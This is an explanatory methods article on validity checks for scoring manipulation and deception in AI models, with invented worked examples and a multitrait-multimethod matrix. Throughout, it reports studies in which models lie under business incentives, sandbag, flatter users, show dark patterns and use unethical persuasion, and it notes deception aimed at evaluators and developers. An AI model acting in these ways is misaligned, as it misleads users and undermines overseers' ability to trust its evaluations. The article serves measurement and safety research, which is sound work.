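# Convergent and Discriminant Validity Checks for Manipulation Evaluations of AI Models

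## What manipulation scores claim and what the validity checks ask

A manipulation evaluation tests whether an AI model influences people, or simulated people, through tactics such as lying, exploiting fear or leaving out important facts. Evaluators often report several scores for each model, one per kind of manipulation. Convergent and discriminant validity checks test whether these scores measure what their labels name, and whether scores with different labels measure different things. Psychologists developed these checks in the 1950s for tests of personality and ability.

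Suppose an evaluator has one language model grade each transcript on three scales, and the tested model scores 0.7 for deception, 0.6 for emotional pressure and 0.7 for omission. The grader may have detected a lie and then marked the whole conversation high on every scale, in which case all three scores reflect one overall impression. A reader will probably still take them as three separate findings: that the model lies, plays on people's feelings and withholds information.

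Psychologists call this a halo effect. Campbell and Fiske (1959) recall an early example in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. Edward Thorndike reported in 1920 that ratings of teachers' intelligence and voice quality correlated at .63, where 1 is a perfect correlation. He thought this was unreasonably high for two things that have so little to do with each other.

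AI evaluations often have one grader fill in several scales. Petri, an open-source auditing tool from Anthropic, has a judge model rate each transcript on scales that include deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Evaluators can use more than one judge, and when Anthropic tested Petri's second version, three models from three companies scored every transcript independently. *DECOR* (Cai, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) is even closer to the invented case, because a single auditing agent scores a response for omission, fabrication, evasion and obscurity, four dimensions from a theory of human deception.

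The row of high scores could have causes other than halo. The environment, meaning the task or simulated setting, may have invited several behaviours at once, as a sales task with a defective product plausibly would. Or models that lie may really be the ones that also apply pressure and omit information. All of these explanations predict the same row of high scores, so we can't tell from the scores alone which is right.

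### What counts as manipulation

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines persuasion as any influence aimed at changing what a person believes or does. Rational persuasion is the benign kind. The influencer is open about their goals, offers facts and reasons, and succeeds only if the evidence holds up when the target examines it. Manipulation deliberately bypasses or weakens the target's ability to reason, for instance by exploiting a cognitive bias or misrepresenting information. Deception is manipulation in which the influencer deliberately causes a false belief. Coercion differs in that it forcibly restricts the person's options.

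The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes several ways philosophers define manipulation. Some define it as influence that bypasses reason, often by staying hidden, but guilt trips and nagging are visible to their targets. Others define it as trickery that plants a false belief, a misplaced emotion or a bad reason, which fits deception well but peer pressure poorly. Still others define it as pressure that stops short of coercion, or as either trickery or pressure. A few doubt that any definition will cover everything people call manipulation.

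The dispute affects how to interpret manipulation scores. If trickery and pressure are unrelated and merely share a name, a model could easily score high on deception and low on emotional pressure, or the reverse, and a single "manipulation" total would not measure any one property. The philosopher Robert Noggle argues instead that both work by inducing a mistake in the target. On that view, a correlation between the two scores would be less surprising, though a shared definition still doesn't guarantee that a model prone to one will be prone to the other.

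Some overlap also comes from the definitions themselves. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, list withholding information among the forms of manipulation, and Cai and colleagues treat omission as one way of deceiving. An omission that leaves the user with a false belief could therefore count towards both the deception score and the omission score in the invented report, even if graders don't confuse the two. The definitions also differ on intent, since Akbulut and colleagues include the word "deliberately" in theirs, whereas Zaman and colleagues judge only the model's outputs and make no claim about its intent.

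### Attempts, effects and conditions

A manipulation score can measure propensity or efficacy. Propensity is how often a model uses manipulative behaviour under stated conditions. Efficacy is how much its messages change the beliefs or actions of their targets.

Akbulut and colleagues measured both propensity and efficacy. For propensity, they had a language model grade responses and counted the share containing at least one of eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency. For efficacy, they asked people for their position on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation with the model, then offered them actions such as signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus. The comparison group read static cards instead of talking to the model. The researchers call the result "persuasive" efficacy, which is a useful caution because honest argument also changes minds,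 so a large effect is not by itself evidence of manipulation.

Propensity did not consistently predict efficacy in their data. The distinction also matters legally because Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm, which a count of cues can't establish.

Dimensions and conditions are just as easy to confuse. A dimension is a kind of manipulation that is scored separately, such as each of the four in DECOR. Broader alignment tests also have dimensions. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) scores 37 behaviours, including strategic deception and self-preservation. A condition is something the experimenter varies, such as the reward for winning or the wording of the instructions.

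The "axes" in Zaman and colleagues' "multi-axis" evaluation are three conditions that they vary (framing, incentive and difficulty), not kinds of manipulation. Each of their six environments has one primary score. In the sales environment it is the share of a seller's answers that are false or misleading, and in the bargaining environment it is whether the model overstates its private valuation by more than 10%. These scores can be used to test whether models rank similarly across environments in how much they manipulate, but not whether deception differs from emotional pressure, because the design has no separate score for each.

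### Correlation and reliability

The construct is the property an evaluator wants a score to measure. The method is everything else about how the score is produced, including the grader, the prompt wording, and the answer format. Method variance is the variation in scores that comes from the method, and a halo is one source of it.

The checks mostly use correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that describes how closely two scores rise and fall together across a set of cases, usually models but sometimes single transcripts. Here are invented rates for five models.

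| Model | Deception | Emotional pressure |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 10% |
| B | 10% | 5% |
| C | 15% | 20% |
| D | 20% | 15% |
| E | 50% | 60% |

Pearson's correlation uses the sizes of the scores. For each model, take the distance of its deception rate from the average deception rate, and multiply it by the distance of its pressure rate from the average pressure rate. Add up the products, then divide by a term that keeps the result between −1 and 1:

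$$r = \frac{\sum (x-\bar{x})(y-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x-\bar{x})^2 \, \sum (y-\bar{y})^2}}$$

For the table this gives 0.97, which looks like near-identity, but it falls to 0.60 without model E. That one extreme model produced most of the apparent agreement.

Spearman's correlation applies the same formula to ranks, so how far ahead model E is doesn't affect it. The correlation is 0.80 with E and 0.60 without. Zaman and colleagues use Spearman to compare how environments rank models, which is sensible when the question is about order. But they tested six models, and with so few, the result can still change a good deal if two models swap places.

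Reliability is the share of a score's variation that would recur if someone repeated the measurement. If a second run of the same test ranks the models very differently, much of the first ranking was noise. Noise also pushes correlations towards zero. Two scores that each have a reliability of 0.6 should correlate at only about 0.6, even if they measure the same construct. A low correlation between "deception" and "omission" scores may therefore mean that the two constructs differ, or only that both scores are unreliable.

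High reliability doesn't rule out a halo effect either, because a grader that lets one bad impression affect its scores on every scale may do the same on the next reading.

### Convergent and discriminant validity

The psychologists Campbell and Fiske defined both reliability and validity as agreement between attempts to measure the same thing. For reliability, the methods should be as similar as possible, and for validity, as different as possible. Campbell and Fiske regarded reliability and validity as regions on a continuum, since methods can be more or less independent.

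Convergent validity is agreement between different methods of measuring the same construct. To check the omission score in the invented report, an evaluator could list the facts a user needs beforehand and use a fixed rule to test whether each one appears in the model's answer. If the rule and the language-model grader rank the models in much the same order, that is convergent evidence, because the grader's general opinion of a conversation cannot affect the rule's score.

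Campbell and Fiske argued that a test can also be invalid because it correlates too highly with tests of other constructs. Discriminant validity is evidence that measures of different constructs are not so highly correlated that they effectively measure the same thing. Their classic example of failure is a 1930s test of "social intelligence." Three of its subtests correlated with one another at between .23 and .31, but with parts of an ordinary mental ability test at between .29 and .48. These correlations provided no evidence that the test measured a separate ability.

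In the invented report, the language model's omission score should agree better with the rule's omission score than with the language model's own score for emotional pressure. Campbell and Fiske thought that most measures of individual differences would fail this demanding comparison, which requires at least two dimensions and two methods. With one grader and three scales, a high correlation between scales could come from the behaviours or from the grader, and more data of the same kind won't separate the two. Campbell and Fiske proposed putting all these correlations in one table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix.

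The correlation between different dimensions of manipulation should be judged by comparing it with other correlations. *The Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Trochim's guide for students of research methods, defines discriminant validity as finding that concepts that should be unrelated are in fact unrelated. That standard is too strict for manipulation, because deception and emotional pressure might well go together in real models, and a correlation of 0.5 between them would not make either score useless.

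### How often benchmark authors check

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading machine learning and language processing conferences between 2018 and 2024. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The reviewers looked for signs of construct validity, which is how well a score supports claims about what it is meant to measure.

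Only 53.4% of the reviewed articles presented any evidence of construct validity, and even an argument that the tasks resembled real work could count. The closest item to a convergent check was comparing the benchmark with others for similar phenomena, which 35.2% of the articles did. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. Most articles (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested and noted that this was often a problem for alignment benchmarks.

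These percentages are approximate, since agreement between reviewers averaged .524 (where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance) on a sample of 46 papers that the team reviewed twice. Alignment benchmarks made up only 8.1% of the collection, so the percentages reflect the habits of the field as a whole more than those of manipulation researchers. Bean and colleagues advise authors whose construct has several parts to measure each part separately. This is good advice, but giving each part its own score does not guarantee that the scores measure different things.

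### What depends on the answer

Developers use these scores to compare models. Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a judge model scoring each new model's behavior in simulated scenarios. If the judge treats a certain writing style as evasive, a new model that writes in that style will score as more deceptive than its predecessor even if it doesn't deceive more often.

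Adding scores together raises a different problem. If three scores all reflect one impression, their total counts it three times, but if the scores are distinct, the total loses information. Cai and colleagues score each piece of information on four dimensions, at 0, 0.33, 0.66 or 1, and average the four scores before combining the pieces into a single deception index. A fact that the response omits entirely but does not otherwise distort (1, 0, 0, 0) gets 0.25, practically the same as a fact that it mildly distorts in three ways (0.33, 0.33, 0.33, 0).

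*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) provides evidence that an overall score can lose information about specific behaviours. The eight kinds of misaligned behaviour it covers largely rise and fall together, but deception had a correlation of 0.65 with the overall score, compared with 0.74 to 0.92 for six of the others. Someone who saw only the overall score would therefore learn less about deception than about most of the other behaviours.

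Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes a level for harmful manipulation, which the company labels exploratory. A model reaches this level if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, enough that this could reasonably be expected to add harm on a severe scale. The company also sets "alert thresholds", which may draw on evaluation results and expert assessments, to warn that a model may soon reach such a level. The manipulation level concerns effects on people, so a propensity score, which measures attempts, is relevant only to the extent that attempts predict effects.

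Scores must also meet a stricter standard when they are compared with a threshold than when they are used to rank models. Two graders' scores can correlate perfectly even if one grader gives every model twice the score that the other does. The graders would rank the models in the same order but could still disagree about whether any model exceeds the threshold.

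## Choosing the dimensions, the methods and the cases to compare

Two evaluators can analyze the same transcripts without arithmetic errors and still disagree about whether deception and emotional pressure are separate dimensions. They may have made different choices beforehand about what the construct includes, whether its parts should correlate, and what counts as a case, and no statistic can settle those choices afterwards.

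### When the environment is a dimension and when it is a method

Suppose a model lies in 40% of sales conversations and 5% of salary negotiations. An evaluator who wants to measure a general tendency to deceive should treat the environment as a method. The gap between the two rates is then method variance, and the evaluator needs many environments so that no single one dominates the result. If the evaluator only wants to know whether the model is fit to work as a sales assistant, deception in sales is its own dimension, and a low rate in negotiations doesn't make the sales score less valid.

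Writing out the intended conclusion in advance helps separate the construct from the methods. Selling is part of the construct if the conclusion is "this model deceives customers when it sells", but it is one method among many if the conclusion is "this model deceives people". The grader is nearly always a method, because the intended conclusion is rarely about deception as judged by a particular model such as GPT-4o.

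Some evidence supports the narrower kind of conclusion. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 participants, covering public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India. Manipulation differed between domains and between countries, and they recommend testing a model in the high-stakes settings where people are likely to use it. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) describes a similar pattern in KnownLieBench, where an agent has a business incentive to deceive but no instruction to do so. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 had lying rates near zero in most domains. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Llama 3.1 8B lied much more widely, and the domains where lies were concentrated differed from model to model.

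When different models lie more in different environments, their ranking depends on which environments the evaluator picks. If every model simply lied more in sales, an evaluator could still rank them on sales alone. Zaman and colleagues' six environments make it possible to test whether the ranking depends on this choice.

The same choice comes up for prompts. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) built *The MASK Benchmark* to test whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the benchmark's six types of prompt, which include inventing statistics, defending an earlier falsehood and writing disinformation on request. Ren and colleagues average over the types, which treats type as a method. Someone who thinks that inventing a statistic and defending an earlier falsehood are different tendencies would score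 them as separate dimensions. No type supplied a disproportionate share of the lies, but that finding averages over all the models, so it doesn't show whether the same models lie most under every type.

A paper's vocabulary can mislead, as with Zaman and colleagues' "axes". *DeceptionBench* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "extrinsic dimension" for a set of conditions: neutral prompts, promised rewards and coercive pressure. The model's responses to these conditions, which may be self-interested deception or flattery of the user, could instead supply the dimensions.

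### Constructs whose parts should correlate and constructs whose parts need not

Psychometricians distinguish reflective constructs from formative ones. A reflective construct is a common cause of its indicators. If extraversion makes people talk more at parties and seek out company, the two behaviours should correlate. A formative construct is a combination of its indicators, which need not correlate. Socioeconomic status, for example, combines income, education and occupation, so a rich person who left school at 16 is not evidence against the index.

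In the reflective case, each indicator $x_i$ depends on the construct $\eta$ with some strength $\lambda_i$, plus an error of its own:

$$x_i = \lambda_i \eta + \varepsilon_i$$

If the errors are unrelated, the covariance of two indicators is $\lambda_i \lambda_j$ times the variance of $\eta$. Two good indicators must therefore correlate. In the simplest formative case the equation runs the other way, with the construct $C$ as a weighted sum:

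$$C = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_kx_k$$

Nothing in this equation constrains the correlations among the parts, which may be positive, zero or negative.

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) measured six "dark patterns" in chatbots, such as brand bias (favouring the developer's own products) and anthropomorphization (posing as a person). GPT-4 showed brand bias in 64% of the relevant conversations and anthropomorphization in 13%, while the figures for Mixtral 8x7B were 8% and 76%. Contrasts like this would be hard to explain if one underlying tendency drove all six patterns. They are compatible with treating the patterns as an index of commercially motivated faults, which is closer to how Kran and colleagues chose them, since they worked mainly from the incentives of subscription chatbots.

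The choice also matters when researchers drop part of a measure. Kran and colleagues experimented with nine patterns and kept six. Dropping three mostly reduces precision if the patterns are interchangeable signs of one tendency, but it changes what is measured if they are components of an index.

Averaging the scores doesn't show whether the evaluator considers the construct formative or reflective. Cai and colleagues average four dimensions into one deception index, but people also average reflective indicators to reduce noise. The evaluator has to say which kind of construct it is, preferably before seeing the data. Otherwise, an evaluator whose scores fail to correlate can always explain the result away by calling the construct formative.

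A formative construct still needs validity checks. Each part needs convergent evidence, even if the parts are unrelated. The evaluator also has to justify the list of parts and their weights on outside grounds, such as how much harm each part does. A mixed structure is quite plausible for manipulation. Deception might be a reflective construct with several indicators, while "manipulation" is just the total of deception, pressure and whatever else the evaluator includes.

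### Three accounts of validity

Philosophers and psychologists disagree about what it means for a score to measure a construct. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) compares three accounts and asks which suits language models.

Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed the nomological account in 1955. On this view, a construct gets its meaning from its place in a network of relations to other constructs and to observations. An evaluator of deception would specify the network first, predicting, say, that deception scores will correlate strongly with omission scores and hardly at all with factual knowledge. If the measured correlations differ from the predictions, the score fails the check, but either the test or the network could be wrong. Freiesleben suggests suspecting the benchmark first, since benchmark design in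 machine learning is still immature. This is sensible for his main example, reasoning, because psychologists have a mature theory of human abilities to start from. No comparably mature theory exists for manipulation by AI models, so a failed prediction may just have been a poor guess.

The inferential account, which comes from Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, treats validity as a property of the conclusions people draw from a score and the uses they make of it. Validity fails when a conclusion is unsupported, even if the score itself is sound. For example, a high rate of manipulative cues does not prove that a model will change voters' minds, because propensity did not consistently predict efficacy in Akbulut and colleagues' studies. Freiesleben objects that the account makes validity depend on so many considerations, including the ethics of using a test, that it gives little help in saying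 what the construct is.

Denny Borsboom's causal account of validity is the most demanding, because it requires that the property exist and that differences in it cause the differences in scores. A deception score fails this test if it goes up because the grader dislikes long answers, or if models have no such property. Freiesleben thinks the requirement is too strict for language models at present. Researchers who study their internal mechanisms have mostly isolated narrow things, such as a representation of the Golden Gate Bridge or a procedure for addition.

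The nomological and causal accounts lead to different conclusions about scores affected by a halo effect. If the network predicted positive correlations between deception, omission and pressure, scores that correlate only because of a halo would pass the nomological test but fail on the causal account. Borsboom's complaint that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size" applies to this case. Freiesleben correctly replies that a causal structure, if it exists, will produce systematic correlations, so agreement with the network is at least necessary, but this doesn't help to detect a halo.

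An evaluator can apply the causal account's standard to the method and leave open whether models really possess a deceptive disposition. If a different grader scores the same transcripts and the scores shift by more than they do when the original grader repeats its work, the change of grader caused the shift. Freiesleben notes a proposal to treat the accounts as complementary, and in practice an evaluator probably needs all of them: a network to predict the correlations, experiments to find artifacts, and an argument linking the score to the decision it informs.

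### Models and transcripts as cases

A correlation describes a particular set of cases, and changing the cases can reverse its sign. The table gives invented scores from 0 to 10 for three transcripts from each of three models. Each cell lists the deception score first, then the emotional pressure score.

| Model | Transcript 1 | Transcript 2 | Transcript 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 3 | 2, 2 | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |
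| B | 4, 6 | 5, 5 | 6, 4 | 5, 5 |
| C | 7, 9 | 8, 8 | 9, 7 | 8, 8 |

Deception and pressure correlate at +1 across the three models' averages, but at −1 across the transcripts within each model. This could easily happen, because model C might be more manipulative in every way than model A, while a model that lies successfully in a given conversation has no need to apply pressure.

Treating all nine transcripts as cases gives a correlation of 0.80, which describes neither the pattern between models nor the pattern within them. In the formula for Pearson's correlation, differences between models contribute +54 to the sum of products and differences within models contribute −6, for a total of 48. The correlation would fall if the models were more alike, even if the pattern within each model stayed the same.

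The choice of correlation depends on the decision. A company choosing between models needs the correlation across models, while an engineer building a monitor to flag bad conversations with a particular model needs the correlation across that model's transcripts. Halo effects can appear at both levels. If a grader scores one conversation too harshly on every dimension, the correlation within a model rises, but averaging many transcripts dilutes the effect. Averaging doesn't remove a grader's bias against a model's usual style, because that bias affects every transcript.

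Missing cases can also distort the comparison. *LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gave eight models the same unethical persuasion tasks and scored each model's strategies only on the tasks that model accepted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused most of the tasks but used unethical strategies heavily in the rest. Mistral 7B accepted most of them, so the two models' strategy scores are based on different sets of tasks, and the ones Claude accepted may well have been unusual. An evaluator could compare strategies only on the tasks that every model accepted, though that may leave very few.

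The usual formulas for the uncertainty of a correlation assume independent cases, but models from one company share training data and methods, so an evaluator may have fewer independent cases than models. Kran and colleagues found that models of the same family show similar levels of dark patterns. The four Claude models they tested have average rates between 30% and 36%, while all 14 models range from 30% to 61%. When the published averages are grouped by company, differences between the five companies account for about 90% of the variance.

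A standard correction converts $n$ related cases into an equivalent number of independent ones, for the purpose of estimating an average:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here $m$ is the typical number of models per family and $\rho$ is the correlation between members of the same family. For the DarkBench averages, $m$ is about 3.3 (weighted by family size) and $\rho$ is about 0.87, so the 14 models provide about as much information as five independent ones. The estimate of $\rho$ is rough because there are so few companies. The effective sample size for a correlation between two scores shrinks in much the same way if models in the same family tend to have similar values on both scores. For example, Ren and colleagues correlate honesty with training compute across 27 models from only five families.

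Checkpoints, meaning saved versions of one model from different stages or kinds of training, are even more closely related. *Mitigating Deceptive Alignment via Self-Monitoring* (2025) gives deception rates for seven versions of Llama 3.1 8B, ranging from 0.206 to 0.374, and seven of Qwen2.5 7B. These 14 versions aren't independent models, because they differ mainly in how researchers trained them. A correlation across them would show whether training that lowers one score also lowers another. That is useful to know, but the correlation could arise because the training data targeted both behaviours, and it needn't hold across unrelated models.

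An evaluator with a mixed collection of models can pick one model per family, or compute uncertainty by resampling whole families instead of single models. Both approaches correctly give wider margins of error than treating every model as independent.

### Which evaluations cross dimensions with methods

A design crosses dimensions with methods if every method scores every dimension. Using a single grader for every dimension doesn't remove the halo problem. If each dimension has its own grader instead, a low correlation could mean that the dimensions differ or only that the graders do. To change either the dimension or the grader while holding the other fixed, the evaluator needs every grader to score every dimension.

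The next table applies this test to seven published evaluations. The oldest, MACHIAVELLI, covers deception, manipulation and power-seeking. Park, Goldstein and colleagues describe its settings as text-based adventure games. Two unrelated benchmarks are called DeceptionBench. Huang and colleagues' benchmark has 150 scenarios in domains such as healthcare and education. The one in *Mitigating Deceptive Alignment via Self-Monitoring* has 180 scenarios and counts a response as deceptive only if the model's reasoning agrees with its answer to a neutral question but its final answer does not. *OpenDeception* simulates dialogues between an AI agent and a user. PersuSafety is Liu and colleagues' benchmark.

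| Evaluation | Dimensions | Environments | Answer format and grader | Method crossed with dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACHIAVELLI | Deception, manipulation, power-seeking | Text adventure games | Moves in a game; labels from a language model | Environment |
| DarkBench, Kran and colleagues | Six dark patterns | 660 prompts, with a separate set for each pattern | Free text; three language models | Grader |
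| MASK, Ren and colleagues | Lying, with factual accuracy for comparison | Six types of pressure prompt | Free text; a language model extracts the claim and a program compares it with the model's belief | None, as there is one dimension |
| DeceptionBench, Huang and colleagues | Egoistic and sycophantic deception | Five domains | Replies and reasoning, some over several turns | Probably environment |
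| DeceptionBench, *Mitigating Deceptive Alignment via Self-Monitoring* | Five categories, including sycophancy and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) | 180 scenarios, sorted by category | Reasoning and final answer; GPT-4o | None |
| OpenDeception, *OpenDeception* | Deceptive intent, user susceptibility | 50 scenarios | Reasoning and dialogue; a separate trained network for each score | None |
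| PersuSafety, Liu and colleagues | 15 unethical strategies in four categories | Six topics | Dialogue with a simulated target; Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Environment |

None of the seven evaluations clearly measures each of its dimensions with several graders and in several environments, so each can rule out only some artifacts. Because three models grade every DarkBench response, a researcher can check whether Claude and GPT-4o agree about which chatbots sneak, meaning that they change the sense of a text they were asked to rephrase. But sneaking occurs in 79% of the relevant conversations and sycophancy in 13%, and this gap may be due as much to the prompts as to the models. The sneaking prompts ask for a rewrite of an opinion, whereas the sycophancy prompts mostly voice conspiracy theories or pseudoscience.

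Kran and colleagues instructed their graders to label every response for all six patterns. Those labels could show how often sycophancy, for example, appears in answers to the prompts that seek friendship, which would partly cross pattern with prompt type.

PersuSafety's judge scores all 15 strategies in every conversation, so a researcher can check whether deception and threats occur together in financial scams and in misinformation. But if the single judge has a halo effect, where its impression of one strategy affects its scores for the others, the resulting correlation would appear in every topic and look like a stable finding. OpenDeception uses one network to grade intent and another to grade susceptibility. If the two scores hardly correlate, a researcher can't tell whether the constructs or the networks are responsible.

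*SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026), a test of deception in software engineering, comes closer to a full crossing. It has ten scenarios for active deception and ten for passive deception at each of six stages of a software project. Each scenario has three versions, one with a neutral prompt, one with a reward and one with pressure, and each version appears in both Chinese and English, for a total of 720 instances. Language can serve as a method. A model's rate of active deception in Chinese should agree better with its rate of active deception in English than with its rate of passive deception in Chinese. If it doesn't, the distinction between active and passive deception is doubtful.

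### Kinds of deception that few evaluations cover

Even a fully crossed design provides no evidence about dimensions that the evaluator left out. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) can help evaluators find such dimensions. It classifies deceptive output by its mechanism, by its object (what the model misrepresents) and by how goal-directed it is. It also records the audience, which can be users, evaluators or the developers who train the model.

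The three mechanisms are fabrication (stating something false), omission (failing to supply a relevant truth) and pragmatic distortion (misleading people with true statements, through framing or selective emphasis). All 50 benchmarks in the survey test fabrication, but only 18% test omission. Three benchmarks (6%), including PersuSafety, touch on pragmatic distortion, none as its main subject.

Coverage of objects is uneven too. Of the 50 benchmarks, 21 cover claims about the outside world, but only three cover false attribution, such as invented citations, and only four cover promises that the model doesn't intend to keep. Evaluators and developers are supposed to catch deception, but only 16% of the benchmarks concern deception of evaluators and 6% deception of developers, compared with 76% for deception of users.

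Shi and colleagues built their categories from the existing literature and do not claim that the list is complete. The list covers only deception, so it excludes guilt trips and other forms of pressure unless they mislead. Still, the imbalance is large enough to limit what anyone can conclude from published scores. Evidence that omission is distinct from fabrication requires scores for both from at least two methods, and most benchmarks have no omission score. Shi and colleagues code MASK and Huang and colleagues' DeceptionBench as testing only fabrication, so agreement between those two would be convergent evidence about fabrication but not about deception in general.

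Mechanism and object can both serve as dimensions, since a grader can score them from a transcript. Goal-directedness is harder to score this way. A model might recommend a useless supplement because it has learned a falsehood, because training rewarded agreement with users, or because it is pursuing a goal that the falsehood serves. Its words could be identical in all three cases. Shi and colleagues therefore treat goal-directedness as a property of the best explanation for an output, and they recommend varying the incentive to see whether the deception changes with it. A validity study has to include incentive as a condition, because a grader who sees only the final answer can only guess at a "strategic deception" score.

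Omission and distortion are rare in benchmarks partly because they are hard to score. Scoring omission requires specifying what the model should have said, and scoring distortion requires judging what a reader would infer. Shi and colleagues suggest building parallel versions of existing fabrication tests. MASK, for example, checks whether a model under pressure misstates facts such as the 2020 US poverty rate of 11.4%. A parallel version could check whether the model leaves the figure out of a briefing that needs it, and another could check whether it reports the figure but frames it to mislead. Because all three tests would use the same fact, differences between their scores could not come from the choice of topic.

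## Building and reading a multitrait-multimethod matrix

In a fully crossed design, every model gets a score for each combination of dimension and grader. The evaluator then correlates these scores with one another and arranges the correlations in a multitrait-multimethod matrix.

The matrix below uses invented numbers. Two language-model graders scored the same set of AI models for deception (D), emotional pressure (P) and omission (O), so each model has six scores. D1 is the deception score from grader 1, D2 is the one from grader 2, and so on.

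| | D1 | P1 | O1 | D2 | P2 | O2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | (0.80) | | | | | |
| P1 | 0.70 | (0.80) | | | | |
| O1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | (0.80) | | | |
| D2 | **0.45** | 0.35 | 0.35 | (0.80) | | |
| P2 | 0.35 | **0.45** | 0.35 | 0.70 | (0.80) | |
| O2 | 0.35 | 0.35 | **0.45** | 0.70 | 0.70 | (0.80) |

### The four kinds of entry

The numbers in brackets are reliabilities, meaning the correlation between each score and a repeat of the same measurement. Campbell and Fiske put these on the diagonal instead of each score's correlation with itself, which is always 1. In the example, the evaluator ran the whole evaluation twice with fresh conversations, and each score correlated at 0.80 with its repeat. Regrading the old transcripts would probably have given a higher figure, because it leaves out chance variation in the conversations.

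The three bold numbers are correlations between the two graders' scores for the same dimension. These "monotrait-heteromethod" (same trait, different method) correlations are the evidence for convergent validity, and Campbell and Fiske call them the validity diagonal.

The six values of 0.70 are correlations between different dimensions scored by the same grader, or "heterotrait-monomethod" values. They form one triangle for each grader. An evaluation with a single grader produces only one of these triangles, which is why its correlations are hard to interpret.

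The remaining six values, each 0.35, are correlations between scores that differ in both dimension and grader ("heterotrait-heteromethod"). Trochim notes that these should generally be the lowest in the matrix, since the scores share neither a dimension nor a method. They needn't be zero, because models that deceive more may also use more emotional pressure.

### The criteria

Campbell and Fiske set out four criteria. The one about the size of the correlations on the validity diagonal concerns convergent validity, and the other three concern discriminant validity.

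| Criterion | Result in the example | What failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Same-dimension correlations across methods are "significantly different from zero and sufficiently large to encourage further examination of validity" | 0.45, a pass if there are enough models | The methods don't measure one common thing |
| Each of these correlations is higher than the values in its row and column that share neither dimension nor method | 0.45 against 0.35, a narrow pass | Nothing ties the score to its own label more than to another |
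| A score correlates more highly with the same dimension by another method than with other dimensions by its own method | 0.45 against 0.70, a fail | The method affects the score more than the dimension does |
| The dimensions show the same pattern of correlations in every triangle, within methods and between them | All values in a triangle are equal, so there is no pattern to compare | Relationships between dimensions depend on the method |

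When two methods disagree about a dimension, Campbell and Fiske suggest several explanations. Both methods may be inadequate, or only one may measure the intended construct. For example, one grader might treat every short answer as an omission, and its omission score might then correlate suspiciously well with some other score in the matrix. The construct may also not be a single tendency. Omitting facts in a sales conversation could have little to do with omitting them in a medical one, in which case two good measures would disagree because there is no general tendency for them to measure.

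Campbell and Fiske found that published tests often failed even the comparison with values that share neither dimension nor method. One of their examples concerns a supposed general attitude towards authority. In interviews with 57 people, attitudes to fathers and to bosses correlated at .64, which seems to support the idea. But when one attitude was measured by interview and the other by checklist, the correlations were only .08 and .19. Even the two measures of attitudes to bosses didn't agree (−.10). Someone who infers a general tendency to manipulate from a correlation of .64 between deception and emotional pressure, both scored by one grader, could be making the same mistake.

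Campbell and Fiske discuss a study of rats that badly fails the comparison with other dimensions scored by the same method. Hunger and thirst correlated at .87 when the researcher measured both with an activity wheel. The two scores had reliabilities of .83 and .92, so hunger correlated with thirst about as strongly as with a second measurement of hunger. Trochim turns this comparison into an additional rule, that the reliabilities should be the highest values in the matrix. The invented scores meet this rule because their reliability of 0.80 exceeds the highest correlation between different measures, 0.70.

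Passing all the criteria is evidence only that the dimensions in the matrix are distinct from one another. Campbell and Fiske analysed ratings of 124 clinical psychology students, and assertiveness was one of the best-measured traits. Students' ratings of their own assertiveness correlated at .46 with their teammates' ratings of it, which was enough to pass in a matrix of five fairly different traits. In the full set of 22 traits, however, self-rated assertiveness correlated slightly more (.48) with teammates' ratings of talkativeness. An evaluator who wants to show that deception is distinct should therefore include the dimensions most similar to it, such as omission, as well as ones that are easy to tell apart from it.

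All of these comparisons are uncertain when there are few models. With 25 independent models, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.45 runs from about 0.07 to 0.72, which includes both 0.35 and 0.70. Estimating the correlation to within 0.05 would take almost 1,000 models. An evaluator could easily collect 1,000 transcripts instead, but correlations across transcripts measure something different from correlations across models.

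### Splitting the variance

The gap between 0.70 and 0.35 gives an estimate of the grader's influence, because both sets of correlations compare different dimensions but only the higher ones share a grader. Campbell and Fiske treat this gap as a sign of method variance, provided the scores have similar reliabilities.

A simple additive model extends the idea to the whole matrix. It treats the score that grader $g$ gives a model for dimension $d$ as a sum of four parts:

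$$X_{dg} = C + T_d + M_g + E_{dg}$$

$C$ is common to all six scores. $T_d$ is specific to the dimension, $M_g$ comes from the grader, and $E_{dg}$ is random error. Each part varies from model to model, including $M_g$, since a grader may mark down the style of one model and not another. If the scores have a variance of 1 and the parts are uncorrelated, the correlation between two scores is the total variance of the parts they share.

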